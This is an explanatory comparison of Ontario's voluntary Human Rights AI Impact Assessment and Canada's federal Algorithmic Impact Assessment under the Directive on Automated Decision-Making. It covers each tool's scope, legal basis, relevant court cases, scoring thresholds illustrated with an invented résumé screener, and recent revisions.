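# Ontario's Human Rights AI Impact Assessment and Canada's federal Algorithmic Impact Assessment compared

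## The two assessments, and which organisations and systems each covers

An impact assessment is a structured examination of what a project may do to people or their surroundings, which an organisation usually carries out before the project starts. *Human Rights AI Impact Assessment Backgrounder* (Lindsay and Thomas, 2025) divides it into documenting an undertaking, evaluating its impacts and assigning responsibility for them. Environmental assessments are the most familiar kind, but there are also assessments for privacy and data security. For artificial intelligence (AI), the assessment is generally a long questionnaire that the people who build or buy a system fill in about its purpose, its data, whom it affects and how they plan to limit the harm.

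The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets government-wide rules on information technology, data and privacy, publishes the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (AIA). Most federal departments must complete this questionnaire before they put an automated decision system into use. It covers many kinds of harm, including harm to health, privacy, economic interests and ecosystems. The Law Commission of Ontario and Ontario Human Rights Commission's *Human Rights AI Impact Assessment* (HRIA, 2024) is a questionnaire that any organisation may use voluntarily. It deals almost entirely with discrimination.

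### Who wrote them, and why

The federal questionnaire is more than five years older than Ontario's assessment. It supports the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making (the Directive), which took effect on 1 April 2019 and gave departments a year to comply. Lindsay and Thomas count the AIA among the first AI impact assessments in the world. According to *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat background page for officials, the Directive is meant to keep automated decisions compatible with the principles of administrative law, such as transparency and procedural fairness. Officials consulted public institutions, academics and civil society groups on the AIA, and they release it under an open licence that lets other governments and companies copy it. As of May 2026, it has 106 questions, and the answers place a system at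 one of four impact levels.

The Secretariat reviews the Directive every two years. Until the third review, the Directive covered only services to the public, so it applied to a system that assessed benefit claims but not to one that ranked applicants for a job in the benefits office. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) extended it to internal services, including hiring, performance management and the security screening of employees, from 25 April 2023.

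A fourth review began in summer 2024. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments test systems for infringements of human rights as well as for bias, and that the government declare some uses of AI unacceptable. It also proposed ending the exclusion of the Agents of Parliament, seven watchdog offices that include the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner. IAB Canada's *Policy Summer Reading List*, a bulletin from an online-advertising trade body, lists monitoring for human rights implications among the key elements of the revised Directive that followed. The Secretariat's current account of excluded institutions does not mention the Agents of Parliament, which suggests that this proposal was also adopted.

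The HRIA began with the Law Commission of Ontario (LCO), an independent agency that recommends changes to the province's laws. The LCO has worked on AI since 2019, and its 2022 report *Accountable AI* concluded that Ontario needed its own human rights impact assessment. The LCO then worked with the Ontario Human Rights Commission (OHRC), the statutory body that promotes and protects rights under Ontario's Human Rights Code, on the assessment. The Canadian Human Rights Commission, which receives discrimination complaints against federal bodies and federally regulated companies, also contributed. The partners published the HRIA in November 2024.

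Their reason was a gap they saw in existing tools. The Law Commission of Ontario believes that most AI impact assessments are based on American law, European law or international "ethical AI" norms, and that many cover privacy and data security but leave out human rights. In its consultations, it found Canadian organisations whose own AI policies also left out human rights. Some human rights experts thought a tool confined to bias and discrimination would miss other harms, such as the effect of police surveillance on free speech. Lindsay and Thomas accept that this concern is legitimate, but answer in part that freedoms of expression, religion and association bind governments and not private companies, and the partners wanted one tool for both.

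### The terms that fix the boundaries

The Directive depends on the idea of an *administrative decision*, a decision by a public body that may affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Examples include granting a permit, admitting a traveller to Canada, approving a drug for sale and opening an investigation into a person's conduct. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines the term more technically. It requires an authorised official to be acting under powers from an Act of Parliament or from the prerogative of the Crown, which is executive authority that needs no statute.

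Human rights law forbids discrimination on *protected grounds*, which are characteristics such as race, sex, age, religion or disability. This includes *adverse-effect discrimination*, in which a rule looks neutral but in practice burdens a protected group. The Law Commission of Ontario and the Ontario Human Rights Commission give an example from banking, where postal codes can act as proxies for ethnic origin. A lender whose formula uses postal codes may apply it to every applicant and still turn away far more people from one community than from another.

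### The Directive's five conditions

A system falls under the Directive only if it meets five conditions, which officials explain in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, dated 24 June 2025:

- A federal department uses the system.
- The department developed or procured it after 1 April 2020, or has significantly modified it since.
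- It makes or supports an administrative decision.
- It replaces or assists human judgment.
- It is in production, meaning in use on real cases.

The Directive applies to about 97 institutions listed as departments in certain schedules of the Financial Administration Act. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt under its founding statute. The Canadian Armed Forces are not covered because they are not a department under the Act, although National Defence is. A separate Treasury Board policy exempts national security systems. The Secretariat still asks departments that use such systems in administrative decisions to meet every requirement they can without injury to national security, and it thinks they will sometimes be able to publish an AIA.

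These exclusions have little to do with risk. A mistaken tax decision can hurt a person as badly as a mistaken benefits decision, but only the benefits decision comes from an institution on the list.

The date condition exempts older software until somebody changes it in a way that could affect decisions. Better analytical capabilities, a new client population or a new service would each end the exemption. Routine maintenance, security patches and a change of hosting provider would not, nor would retraining a model if it works much the same afterwards.

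The Directive covers a system that produces a score, a recommendation or even a summary that an officer reads before deciding, even if the officer makes the final decision. The Directive protects "clients", a term that includes businesses, federal employees and non-Canadians living abroad.

The system also does not have to be AI in the usual sense. Simple rule-based software counts if officials wrote the rules from their own experience and discretion, because the program then stands in for their judgment. Software that performs a calculation, or applies a criterion straight from a statute or regulation, does not count. The Secretariat's example is a program that admits only people aged 18 or over because the regulation explicitly requires it.

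The two assessments differ in how they apply to that example. Age is a protected ground, so a legislated cut-off at 18 raises a human rights question, even though it may well be lawful. Automating the cut-off does not bring it under the Directive, because the program does not take over anyone's judgment. The HRIA applies to the program as it would to any other algorithm.

Under the last condition, the Directive does not cover research work such as a prototype running on sample data in a test environment, but it does cover a small pilot whose outputs help to decide real people's cases. However, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to complete the AIA at the start of the design phase and again before production.

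### The HRIA's intended users

The HRIA has no comparable list of conditions. The Law Commission of Ontario and Ontario Human Rights Commission intend it for any public or private organisation that plans to design, implement or rely on an AI system, and they use "AI system" to mean any algorithm or automated decision-making system. It covers both new and existing systems, whether or not they are in production. The commissions want organisations to start the assessment when the system is still an idea, and to repeat it before outsiders get access to the system, within ninety days of a material change, and every year.

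Ontario's assessment covers software vendors, who should complete it before they offer a product to purchasers. The federal Directive puts its duties on the department that uses a system, so a vendor deals with the AIA only through its government customers.

The HRIA is designed around Ontario law but is expected to be useful anywhere in Canada. Its benchmark includes Ontario's Human Rights Code, which covers public and private bodies in the province, and the Canadian Human Rights Act, which covers the federal government and federally regulated industries such as banks, railways and airlines. The benchmark also includes the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which applies only to government action. A retailer in another province could use the same questions but would have to check its answers against that province's human rights statute.

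Some people the LCO consulted thought this scope was too broad. They argued that AI in policing raises different problems from AI in banking, and that a small firm would find the exercise onerous while a large competitor could hand it to a compliance department. Lindsay and Thomas reply that a common tool gives consistency and that each sector can adapt it. They point to Australia, where the human rights commission worked with a bank on a version with questions about creditworthiness, product pricing and automated customer advice. This is a fair reply to the concern about sectors, but it does less to address the concern about small firms, which would have to adapt the tool themselves.

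The LCO also rejects exemptions on principle. It argues that every AI system should get some human rights analysis, even if only enough to establish that the risk is low, and cites a Canadian Human Rights Commission warning that many "low-risk" systems can add up to systemic discrimination. Such broad coverage is easier to adopt because use of the LCO's assessment is voluntary.

### Six hard cases

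The table applies both boundaries to systems near the edge of one or the other.

| System | Directive and AIA | HRIA |
|---|---|---|
| A bank's credit model | Outside: a bank is not a department | Inside |
| An Ontario hospital's triage tool | Outside: the hospital is not a federal department | Inside |
| A federal department's résumé screener | Inside | Inside |
| A Canada Revenue Agency system | Outside: the agency's statute exempts it | Inside |
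| Facial recognition by an Ontario police service | Outside: the service is not a federal department | Inside |
| An email spam filter | Outside: no administrative decision | Inside, but probably low risk |

The bank is an odd fit for an Ontario document because Ontario's Code does not govern banks. But the Law Commission of Ontario and Ontario Human Rights Commission clearly had lenders in mind. They list banking among the services where human rights issues arise, and their fifth question covers information or scores that may influence a decision, such as a credit score. A bank that completes the HRIA has to read "human rights law" as the federal Act.

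The hospital's case has no such complication. Health care is on the same list, and the Human Rights AI Impact Assessment treats prioritising patients as a decision in itself, so a triage tool needs assessment even if a nurse can overrule it.

Both assessments cover résumé-screening software. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat gives a tool that selects the top candidates for interview as an example of what the Directive covers. The Directive did not cover such tools before the 2023 amendments. Only the HRIA would cover a private employer in Toronto using the same software.

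The tax case shows that whether a system requires an AIA can depend on which organisation owns it. The Secretariat also lists estimating the probability that a transaction is fraudulent as an example of a covered activity, so an employment department that ran such a model on benefit payments would have to complete an AIA. The Revenue Agency could run an identical model on tax refunds without completing one, although the 2023 text of the Directive allowed agencies to adopt its requirements by agreement with the Secretariat. The agency is still a federal body under the Canadian Human Rights Act, and the HRIA covers its model.

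Police facial recognition is the most troubling of the six. Ontario has a statute on public sector AI, the Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act of 2024, but Lindsay and Thomas point out that it makes exceptions for criminal justice, including policing. They object that this could leave some of the highest-risk systems effectively unregulated. Some local rules exist, such as the Toronto Police Services Board's AI policy. Of the two assessments, only Ontario's, which is voluntary, covers municipal and provincial forces. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the federal force, has put some of its own systems through the AIA, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024).

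The Secretariat lists the spam filter among the things the Directive does not cover. The HRIA applies to it in principle because it is an algorithm, but its owner would answer "no" to the early questions about decisions, biometrics and the tracking of behaviour. The assessment would then most likely end after a few more questions about the people affected.

### Tools outside administrative decisions

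The LCO's main complaint about the Directive's scope is that the third condition leaves out biometric, behaviour-assessment and fraud-detection systems when departments use them outside administrative decision-making. Lindsay and Thomas consider these among the technologies that most seriously violate human rights.

That complaint depends mostly on the qualification "outside administrative decision-making". The Directive covers much of what people think of as fraud detection. The systems that the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat places within it include facial recognition that picks out people for additional scrutiny, a model that estimates the probability of fraud in a transaction, and anything that generates a score or classification of a client. Opening an investigation into someone's conduct is an administrative decision, so a fraud model that sends files to an investigator is covered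 even though it never rules on a claim.

The Directive still leaves out a narrower set of uses that involve no decision about a particular client, such as using cameras to study how crowds move through a building or analysing behaviour across a whole population to shape a policy. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat invites departments to follow the Directive for systems that support policy decisions, but does not require it. In the fourth review's proposals, the Secretariat moved some way towards the LCO's position by suggesting a separate directive that would name unacceptable uses, such as emotion recognition and the untargeted scraping of facial images. However, the draft wording still referred to "automated decision systems", so it is doubtful how far it would have applied to uses that involve no decision.

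The HRIA covers these tools but, like the federal assessment, gives special weight to decisions. If a system uses biometrics but neither makes nor informs a decision, the Law Commission of Ontario and Ontario Human Rights Commission class it at that stage as not currently high risk. They encourage the organisation to continue the assessment and watch for changes. The system can still be classed as high risk based on later questions about whether it affects a historically disadvantaged group.

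## The law behind each assessment, and what obliges anyone to use it

An organisation that runs an automated system may have up to three duties: to assess the system, to publish the assessment, and not to discriminate. These duties have different sources, and an organisation can have one without the others. A federal department that buys résumé-screening software has all three, while a Toronto retailer that buys the same software has only the duty not to discriminate, whether or not it uses the HRIA.

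### Where the federal duty comes from

The Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers, requires the AIA through its Directive. It issued the Directive under its own Policy on Service and Digital and can amend it without a vote in Parliament. Because the requirement comes from this Directive and not from an Act of Parliament, Lindsay and Thomas can call the AIA mandatory and also write that Canadian law does not yet specifically require AI impact assessments.

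The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 text of the Directive makes one official responsible, normally the assistant deputy minister in charge of the program that uses the system. That official must complete the AIA and release the final results before the system goes into production, and must apply the safeguards required for its impact level. The official must also update the AIA on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change, and consult the department's lawyers from the concept stage.

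The Directive's content comes from administrative law, the rules that courts apply to decisions by public bodies. One of these rules, procedural fairness, entitles people to know the case against them and to answer it, with stronger protections when a decision has more serious consequences. The Directive therefore requires departments to tell people that a system is involved, explain the decision and describe any way to challenge it.

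Legality, another of these principles, means that officials may do only what the law authorises. An official with a statutory power generally cannot pass it to someone else unless a statute permits it, and a computer might count as someone else. Paul Daly, a scholar of administrative law, suggests in *Accountable Automated Decision-making* (Administrative Law Matters, 2023) that this worry led legislatures to expressly allow automated decisions in a few statutes, including Canada's Immigration and Refugee Protection Act. In *Fair Process*, a thesis on automation in the immigration system, Tao (2025) traces the Act's provision to a 2015 bill that came well before the immigration department's machine-learning systems, and notes that no regulations explain how it should work. The Act therefore allows the department to automate a decision, but only the Directive requires it to assess the system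 first.

Daly also warns that a department can follow the Directive and still act unlawfully. The Directive deals mainly with giving people notice, for instance, and less with giving them a real opportunity to respond.

### Consequences and exceptions

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 text of the Directive has a section on consequences, which allows any measure under the Financial Administration Act that the Treasury Board considers appropriate. It also refers officials to a compliance framework that lists consequences separately for institutions and individuals. Daly finds no sanctions for non-compliance in the Directive and describes it as "soft law", meaning guidance that shapes conduct without binding anyone. Tao also calls it non-binding. Both descriptions are too strong for how the Directive works inside government.

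Daly's point is much stronger for someone outside government. The Treasury Board decides whether to impose any of these consequences, and a person whose application a department has refused cannot force the Board to impose them. *To Err Is Human, to Audit Divine*, a paper on the Directive, praises its transparency rules as "a game-changer" for public debate but recommends a formal process for affected people to complain about biased or otherwise faulty results.

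Departments can also ask to be excused from requirements they cannot meet. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2025 guide, a department identifies the requirement and writes a rationale. The responsible assistant deputy minister and the department's chief information officer approve the request before it goes to the Government of Canada's Enterprise Architecture Review Board, so officials control exceptions to the rule as well as the rule itself.

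As of May 2026, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, its Office of the Chief Information Officer maintains the AIA and oversees compliance. The office also helps departments interpret the questions and guides them through publication. Daly proposes adding a specialised watchdog.

### Whether a member of the public can rely on the Directive

People can challenge a federal decision by asking the Federal Court for judicial review, in which a judge examines whether the decision was reasonable and the process fair. The closest the court has come to the issue is a series of immigration cases about Chinook, a Microsoft Excel-based tool that displays information from applicants' files and helps officers prepare reasons. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) reviews five of these rulings.

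In *Haghshenas* (2023), a man who had been refused a work permit argued that AI had helped make the decision. Justice Brown found that a visa officer had made it, and held that the use of AI does not determine whether a decision is reasonable. The applicant in *Raja* (2023) lost because he had no evidence that Chinook had caused the officer to overlook anything or had deprived him of a hearing.

Other applicants won because of ordinary flaws in the officers' decisions. The officer's reasons in *Safarian* (2023) were largely boilerplate and did not make sense, and the officer in *Khosravi* (2023) barely engaged with the applicant's study plan. In *Mehrara* (2024), the court set aside a refusal because the officer had not answered detailed evidence about the applicant's career. The court found no sufficient link between that error and Chinook, although Justice Battista cautioned that routinely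 deleting material generated by such tools may not be best practice.

Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* says *Mehrara* entitles applicants to know "not much at all" about the use of AI. Mondaq's *How to Challenge a Legal Decision Made With AI* interprets a 2025 ruling, *Pjetracaj*, as a sign that judges may start to demand "clear evidence" before treating the use of AI as unfair.

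The judges did not base any of these decisions on the Directive, so the cases leave open whether a member of the public can rely on it. They are also an imperfect guide because the immigration department maintains that Chinook neither makes nor recommends decisions. But if judges reasoned the same way about the Directive, an applicant who wanted to overturn a refusal would have to show how a missing or careless AIA led to an error in their own case.

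That would be hard to prove because, as Administrative Law Matters explains, a judge normally sees only the information that was before the official. If software sends simple visa files for automatic approval and leaves the complicated ones to officers, the officers may gradually become more suspicious of every file they see, but nothing in one applicant's file would reveal it. People whom a system wrongly favours have no reason to sue.

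A challenge can succeed when the technology bears directly on the evidence. In *Barre* (2022), two women lost their refugee status after the government produced photo comparisons that they believed came from facial recognition software, which is known to be unreliable for Black women. The Federal Court quashed the decision, mostly because the decision-maker did not adequately explain the refusal to look into the software's suspected use. The women won under administrative law and did not need any right under the Directive.

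### What departments have published

Departments must publish their final AIA results on the Open Government Portal in both official languages and an accessible format. Tao counted 26 published AIAs as of June 2025, 11 of them from the immigration department. Several more appeared before he finished his thesis that August.

Calculating a compliance rate would also require knowing how many systems fall under the Directive. Tao cites legal scholar Jennifer Raso's view that the Directive covers only a fraction of the government's algorithmic decisions, so a short list could reflect narrow scope as much as noncompliance.

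The timing of publication limits its usefulness. The Directive requires publication only before production, by which time a department has usually spent the money and settled the design. Departments do not have to publish drafts or invite public comment, whereas the government would do both when amending a regulation. In November 2024, the Canada Border Services Agency announced ReportIn, a facial recognition app used as an alternative to detention for people facing removal from Canada. The agency had worked on the app for at least five years before deploying it and publishing an AIA.

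Tao also found that very few of the published AIAs came with the required peer review or analysis of effects on different groups. The immigration department did not release a 2018 peer review of its system for sorting visitor visa applications until January 2025, two years after it published the system's AIA. Its published reviews are short summaries that the department wrote itself.

Departments assess their own systems, and according to Tao none had rated a project as high or very high impact, even when it used facial recognition to facilitate removals. Departments may be automating cautiously, but the officials who answer the questions also have an incentive to rate impact low, because they work for the department that wants the system and a higher level would bring them more work.

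### The human rights laws that apply anyway

No law requires an organisation to complete the HRIA. The duty not to discriminate comes from the three laws that the HRIA uses as its benchmark, and an organisation may be subject to more than one of them. Ontario's Human Rights Code binds public and private bodies in five main areas: jobs, housing, services, unions and contracts. The Canadian Human Rights Act binds federal departments, federally regulated companies, Crown corporations and First Nations governments. The Charter binds only governments, but it protects rights beyond equality, such as the rights to liberty and a fair trial.

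An Ontario ministry must therefore comply with the Code and the Charter, and a federal department with the Act and the Charter. A private landlord in Ontario must comply only with the Code.

Lindsay and Thomas write that these laws take precedence over conflicting legislation. The Charter is part of the Constitution, so courts can refuse to apply a statute that violates it. A clause in the Code gives it priority over other Ontario statutes unless they expressly provide otherwise. The Supreme Court of Canada treats human rights statutes, including the federal Act, as "quasi-constitutional", which means that a legislature must use clear language to override them.

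Human rights law generally takes priority over other laws, but there are exceptions. Governments can justify reasonable limits on Charter rights, and legislatures can override some of those rights by an express declaration. But an ordinary statute or policy that requires an organisation to use a certain system, without mentioning human rights, does not permit that system to discriminate.

Companies told the Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) they worried that another assessment would conflict with AI laws in Europe or the United States. Lindsay and Thomas reply that the Human Rights AI Impact Assessment (HRIA) creates no new legal obligations. A Canadian company that complies with a foreign AI law must still comply with Canadian human rights law.

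### Why a completed assessment is no defence

The Law Commission of Ontario and the Ontario Human Rights Commission warn that an organisation remains liable for discrimination even if it relied on or complied with the HRIA, and that the questionnaire is not legal advice.

Many companies had wanted the HRIA to lead to a certificate that they could advertise, or rely on if someone brought a human rights complaint. They told the LCO that more organisations would use the HRIA if it did. Human rights experts advised against this because discrimination cases depend heavily on their facts and AI systems behave unpredictably. The experts also feared that certified organisations would escape liability for later problems.

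The experts had the better argument because, as Lindsay and Thomas explain, the HRIA assesses what a system might do, whereas human rights enforcement in Ontario deals with what has happened to a particular person. A lender might test its credit model carefully in January, then start turning away members of one ethnic group in June because its customers or data have changed. A certificate from January would not show that the June refusals were lawful.

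Organisations have less incentive to use the HRIA because completing it gives them no immunity and may leave a written record of a problem they failed to fix. It does give them a chance to find the problem before it harms anyone and leads to a complaint.

### Legislation on AI

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in 2022 as part of a larger bill on privacy and data, would have extended a federal duty to assess AI systems to the private sector. Those responsible for "high-impact" systems would have had to identify, assess and mitigate the risks of harm or biased output, with the details left to regulations. The bill died when the government prorogued Parliament. The Act would not have replaced the AIA, because it left out most government services. The national AI strategy of June 2026 promised new federal legislation but does not itself require anyone to assess a system.

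Ontario's Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024 provides for certain public bodies to develop an "accountability framework" for their use of AI, and for rules on disclosure and reporting. The Act does not mention human rights, and most of its effect depends on regulations. In March 2025, Lindsay and Thomas found it unclear what the regulations would require, which systems they would cover, and whether or when the government would make them.

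The province's Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Directive, dated 1 December 2024, is more concrete. Like the federal Directive, it is a policy, not a statute. Ontario ministries and agencies must explain why they use an AI system, assess its risks, plan how to control them and report on the results. They must also tell people when they are dealing directly with an AI system, such as a chatbot, or when AI contributes to a decision that directly affects them. The policy does not explicitly require an impact assessment or prescribe a questionnaire, although Lindsay and Thomas think the HRIA could meet some of its requirements.

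Private employers in Ontario have a narrower duty under the Working for Workers Four Act, 2024. An employer that uses AI to screen, assess or select applicants must disclose this in a public job advertisement, but does not have to examine whether the software discriminates.

The table sets out the three duties for five kinds of organisation.

| Organisation | Duty to assess | Duty to publish the assessment | Human rights law that binds it |
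|---|---|---|---|
| Federal department | Yes, through the AIA, if the system falls under the Directive | Yes | Canadian Human Rights Act and Charter |
| Canada Revenue Agency | None under the Directive | None under the Directive | Canadian Human Rights Act and Charter |
| Ontario ministry | Yes, a risk assessment in no set form | No, but it must disclose some uses of AI | Human Rights Code and Charter |
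| Bank | No AIA or HRIA required | No | Canadian Human Rights Act |
| Ontario retailer | No AIA or HRIA required | No, but it must disclose AI used in hiring | Human Rights Code |

### Should the law require a human rights assessment?

There is little evidence that organisations use the HRIA. The University of Waterloo has adapted it for teachers. Others may be using it without the public knowing, because organisations do not have to report completing it.

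Many people the LCO consulted expected a voluntary tool to fail. They thought organisations would not complete it thoroughly unless the law required them to, and feared "ethics washing", in which a company advertises its commitment to ethical AI without seriously complying with human rights law. Others, particularly concerned about the private sector, preferred to let organisations adopt and adapt the tool as they wished. They argued that detailed rules could deter innovation, fit some uses badly and fall behind the technology.

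In Lindsay and Thomas's account, the LCO accepted part of each argument. It concluded that a purely voluntary assessment is not enough, and that federal and provincial statutes should require public and private organisations to assess how their AI systems affect human rights. Regulations were its second choice. But it would keep the questions themselves out of the legislation, so that standards and policies could adapt them to different sectors. The European Union's AI Act and Colorado's AI statute, both adopted in 2024, similarly required assessments of certain high-risk systems without supplying a questionnaire.

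The LCO regards the federal Directive and AIA as largely following this model. They separate the obligation from the questionnaire, but the obligation lacks the statutory basis that the LCO considers best. In *Artificial Intelligence and automated decision-making in Immigration Law*, the Canadian Bar Association's immigration section welcomes the Directive and the AIA but says the immigration statute and its regulations urgently need provisions on automated decisions.

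Some private companies told the LCO that organisations might avoid the HRIA if they had to disclose the risks they found, including risks they had already dealt with. A statutory duty would stop organisations from skipping the assessment, but they could still understate the risks.

The LCO would require governments and public agencies to post at least a summary of each HRIA on a public register, because experience shows that they may fail to disclose AI systems even after promising to. It is more tentative about private companies, suggesting that disclosure could depend on the level of risk.

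The LCO also wants someone outside the organisation to evaluate each high-risk system, or at least to review its HRIA. It thinks self-assessment can work when the risk is low, but not when human rights are at stake. Commercial auditors could do some of this work, but Lindsay and Thomas worry about their independence and about lax oversight, and want some government supervision for high-risk systems.

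The proposal's success would depend most on outside review. A legal duty and a public summary both give an organisation reasons to describe its system as harmless, and federal departments have rarely rated their own projects as high impact. A reviewer with access to the system and its data could challenge that description. But the organisation's own answers would help determine whether its system counts as high-risk, and so whether a reviewer sees it.

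## How the federal assessment turns answers into an impact level

The AIA calculates a system's impact level from the department's own answers. Officials can change the level only by completing a new AIA with updated information. The level determines how much outside review and human involvement the system needs.

### Points and cut-offs

In the version that the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat described in May 2026, 65 of the 106 questions measure risk. The points for these answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169.

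| Risk area | What it covers | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Personal information, sources, security classification, bias | 16 | 55 |
| Impact | Effects on people and the environment, and how long they last | 20 | 52 |
| Project | Reasons for automating, clients served, legal authority | 10 | 22 |
| System | Capabilities, developers, accountability | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Explainability, learning in use, protected characteristics | 9 | 15 |
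| Decision | The type of administrative decision | 1 | 8 |

The impact level depends on the score as a percentage of 169. Level I (little to no impact) runs from 0% to 25%, Level II (moderate) from 26% to 50%, Level III (high) from 51% to 75%, and Level IV (very high) from 76% to 100%.

The other 41 questions are about how the department manages the risks. Four of them, worth up to 10 points, deal with consultation. The remaining 37, worth up to 67, deal with data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. If the department earns at least 80% of these 77 mitigation points, it can deduct 15% from its raw impact score.

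Since 80% of 77 is 61.6, a department needs 62 points. Any lower score has the same effect as zero, and points above 62 make no difference. A department can miss 15 points and still qualify, so it could consult nobody and lose all 10 points for consultation.

The deduction changes the level only when the raw score is not far above a cut-off. A raw score between 51% and about 59% drops from Level III to Level II, and one between 76% and about 88% drops from Level IV to Level III. A system with every possible risk point would still be at Level IV after the deduction, with a score of 85%.

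### An invented résumé screener

Suppose a federal department receives 2,000 applications for a group of clerical jobs. It buys software trained on past applicants' files and the department's decisions about whom to hire. The software scores each résumé and rejects all but the 100 highest-scoring applicants, whom a manager interviews.

The department's answers give the screener 90 risk points: 32 for data, 26 for impact, 12 for project, 8 for system, 8 for algorithm and 4 for decision. That is 53% of 169, so the raw score puts the screener at Level III.

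If the department also has 62 mitigation points, it deducts 15% of 90, which leaves 76.5 points. This is 45% of the maximum, so the screener falls to Level II. With 61 mitigation points, the screener stays at 53%, which is Level III.

### What the level changes

An appendix to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's April 2023 text of the Directive lists the safeguards for each impact level. The Treasury Board has since amended the Directive, but according to the Secretariat's 2026 account of the AIA, the type of peer review and the extent of human involvement still depend on the level.

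The rule on human involvement matters most for the screener. Under the 2023 text, a Level II system may make decisions without direct human involvement, so the software could reject 1,900 people by itself. At Level III, the process must include specific points where a person can intervene, and a human must make the final decision, so someone in the department would have to take responsibility for those rejections.

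Level III also requires approval from the deputy head, the department's most senior official, before the system can operate. Level IV requires approval from the Treasury Board, while Levels I and II require neither. Staff need only documentation on the system at Level II, but they must complete training courses at Level III.

Peer review begins at Level II, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, so the screener needs it with either score. The 2023 text requires at least one qualified expert at Level II and two by Level IV. An expert can be, for example, an academic, a specialist from another government or a paid contractor. A department can instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

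The duty to explain decisions also grows with the impact level. At Level I, a department must publish a general explanation of common results. At the higher levels, it must give the client an explanation with any decision that denies a benefit or service or involves regulatory action. This wording suits a refused benefit claim better than a rejected job application, since a department might argue that a job is neither a benefit nor a service.

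In the example, one mitigation point determines whether a person has to make the rejections and whether the deputy head has to approve the software. Officials can see how close they are to the threshold because version 0.10.0 of the online tool, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, displays the raw, mitigation and current scores. Under its instructions, they can use it as many times as they need. A team with 61 mitigation points would therefore have a reason to look for one more, and might add a useful safeguard or merely read one of the questions more generously.

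### Timing and unknown answers

If a department completes the AIA during the design phase, the assessment can still influence its plans. Repeating it before launch lets the department check that its answers describe the system it built.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) shows that many questions are worded differently at each stage. For example, a department states at design whether it will test its datasets for bias, then states before launch whether it has a documented process for doing so. The first result therefore depends partly on promises, and a department that breaks them could lose the deduction and move up a level shortly before launch.

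After launch, each department decides how often to review its AIA. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems that are at Level III or IV, affect many clients or operate in rapidly changing conditions.

Officials who do not know an answer must select the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but on risk questions it can make software look safer when officials know less about it. For example, if the screener's buyers do not know whether its workings are difficult to explain, they must choose the answer that adds the fewest points.

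A few questions reduce this problem by offering "unsure" as an answer. Officials can choose it when asked whether the training data represent the department's clients or whether biases in the data could lead to discrimination. They must then explain why they are unsure, so readers of the published AIA can at least see what officials don't know.

### Where discrimination enters the score

Departments rate how much a decision could affect people's rights or freedoms, on a four-step scale from "little to no impact" to "very high impact". They must also describe which human rights frameworks they considered. A second rating covers equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy together.

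Equality shares one rating with three other interests. Health, economic interests and the environment each have their own rating of the same kind, and the environment has a second for the effects of developing, running and maintaining the system.

The more specific questions on discrimination are spread across the questionnaire. In the algorithm section of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2025 text, the department states whether the system considers protected characteristics and whether anyone has checked for variables that could be proxies for them. The screener might never see an applicant's sex but mark people down for employment gaps, which would disadvantage many women who had taken parental leave.

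The impact section covers whether the department has assessed the system's performance for people with "a range of personal and intersectional identity factors". *Intersectional* refers to combinations of characteristics. For example, a screening system might treat women and older applicants fairly on average but still treat older women unfairly. A separate question covers testing with people with different disabilities.

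Three mitigation questions also deal directly with bias. One covers documented processes for testing datasets, and another covers steps against discrimination in building and testing the model. The third is whether the department has applied Gender-based Analysis Plus to the data. This is the federal government's standard method for examining how a policy affects different groups, based on factors such as gender, age, race and disability.

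A careful team answering these questions would find most of the ways a screener could go wrong, but would get much less help deciding what to do about them. A department that finds differences in performance before launch must answer yes or no to whether they are "justified", and the question includes no legal test for deciding. An official could reasonably think a difference was justified because it made the software more accurate, but that may not be an adequate defence under human rights law.

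The World Privacy Forum warns that scored assessments in general can create risks of their own through error or misinterpretation, especially without good guidance. It also warns that attempts to remove bias have gone wrong by simplifying legal concepts such as disparate impact, the American counterpart of adverse-effect discrimination. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has written a guide to completing the AIA, partly to make answers more consistent. Guidance can help officials understand a question, but a yes-or-no answer still does not record how strong the justification was.

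### What the fourth review changed

Many of the questions on discrimination come from the fourth review of the Directive. In fall 2024, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed questions on proxies, performance for people with different identity factors, barriers for people with disabilities, and reducing bias during development. All of these appear in the spring 2025 text, which also added a reference to intersectionality to the question on identity factors, along with follow-up questions about whether differences are justified.

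Other proposals were not adopted, including a checklist on which departments would mark the groups subject to the system, such as Indigenous peoples, racialized people, women and seniors. The 2025 text instead has a yes-or-no question about whether the program serves "equity denied groups", with space to name them. This lets departments give a fuller answer, but they may overlook a group that a list would have reminded them of.

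The review also dropped a question about whether a system's effectiveness would outweigh its potential impacts. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Modifications du texte de l'outil EIA copie propre* includes another proposed question, about systems that would pose undue risks to clients under the planned rules on unacceptable uses, but it is also missing from the 2025 text. Without it, the AIA has no question that directly identifies a system the government should not use at all.

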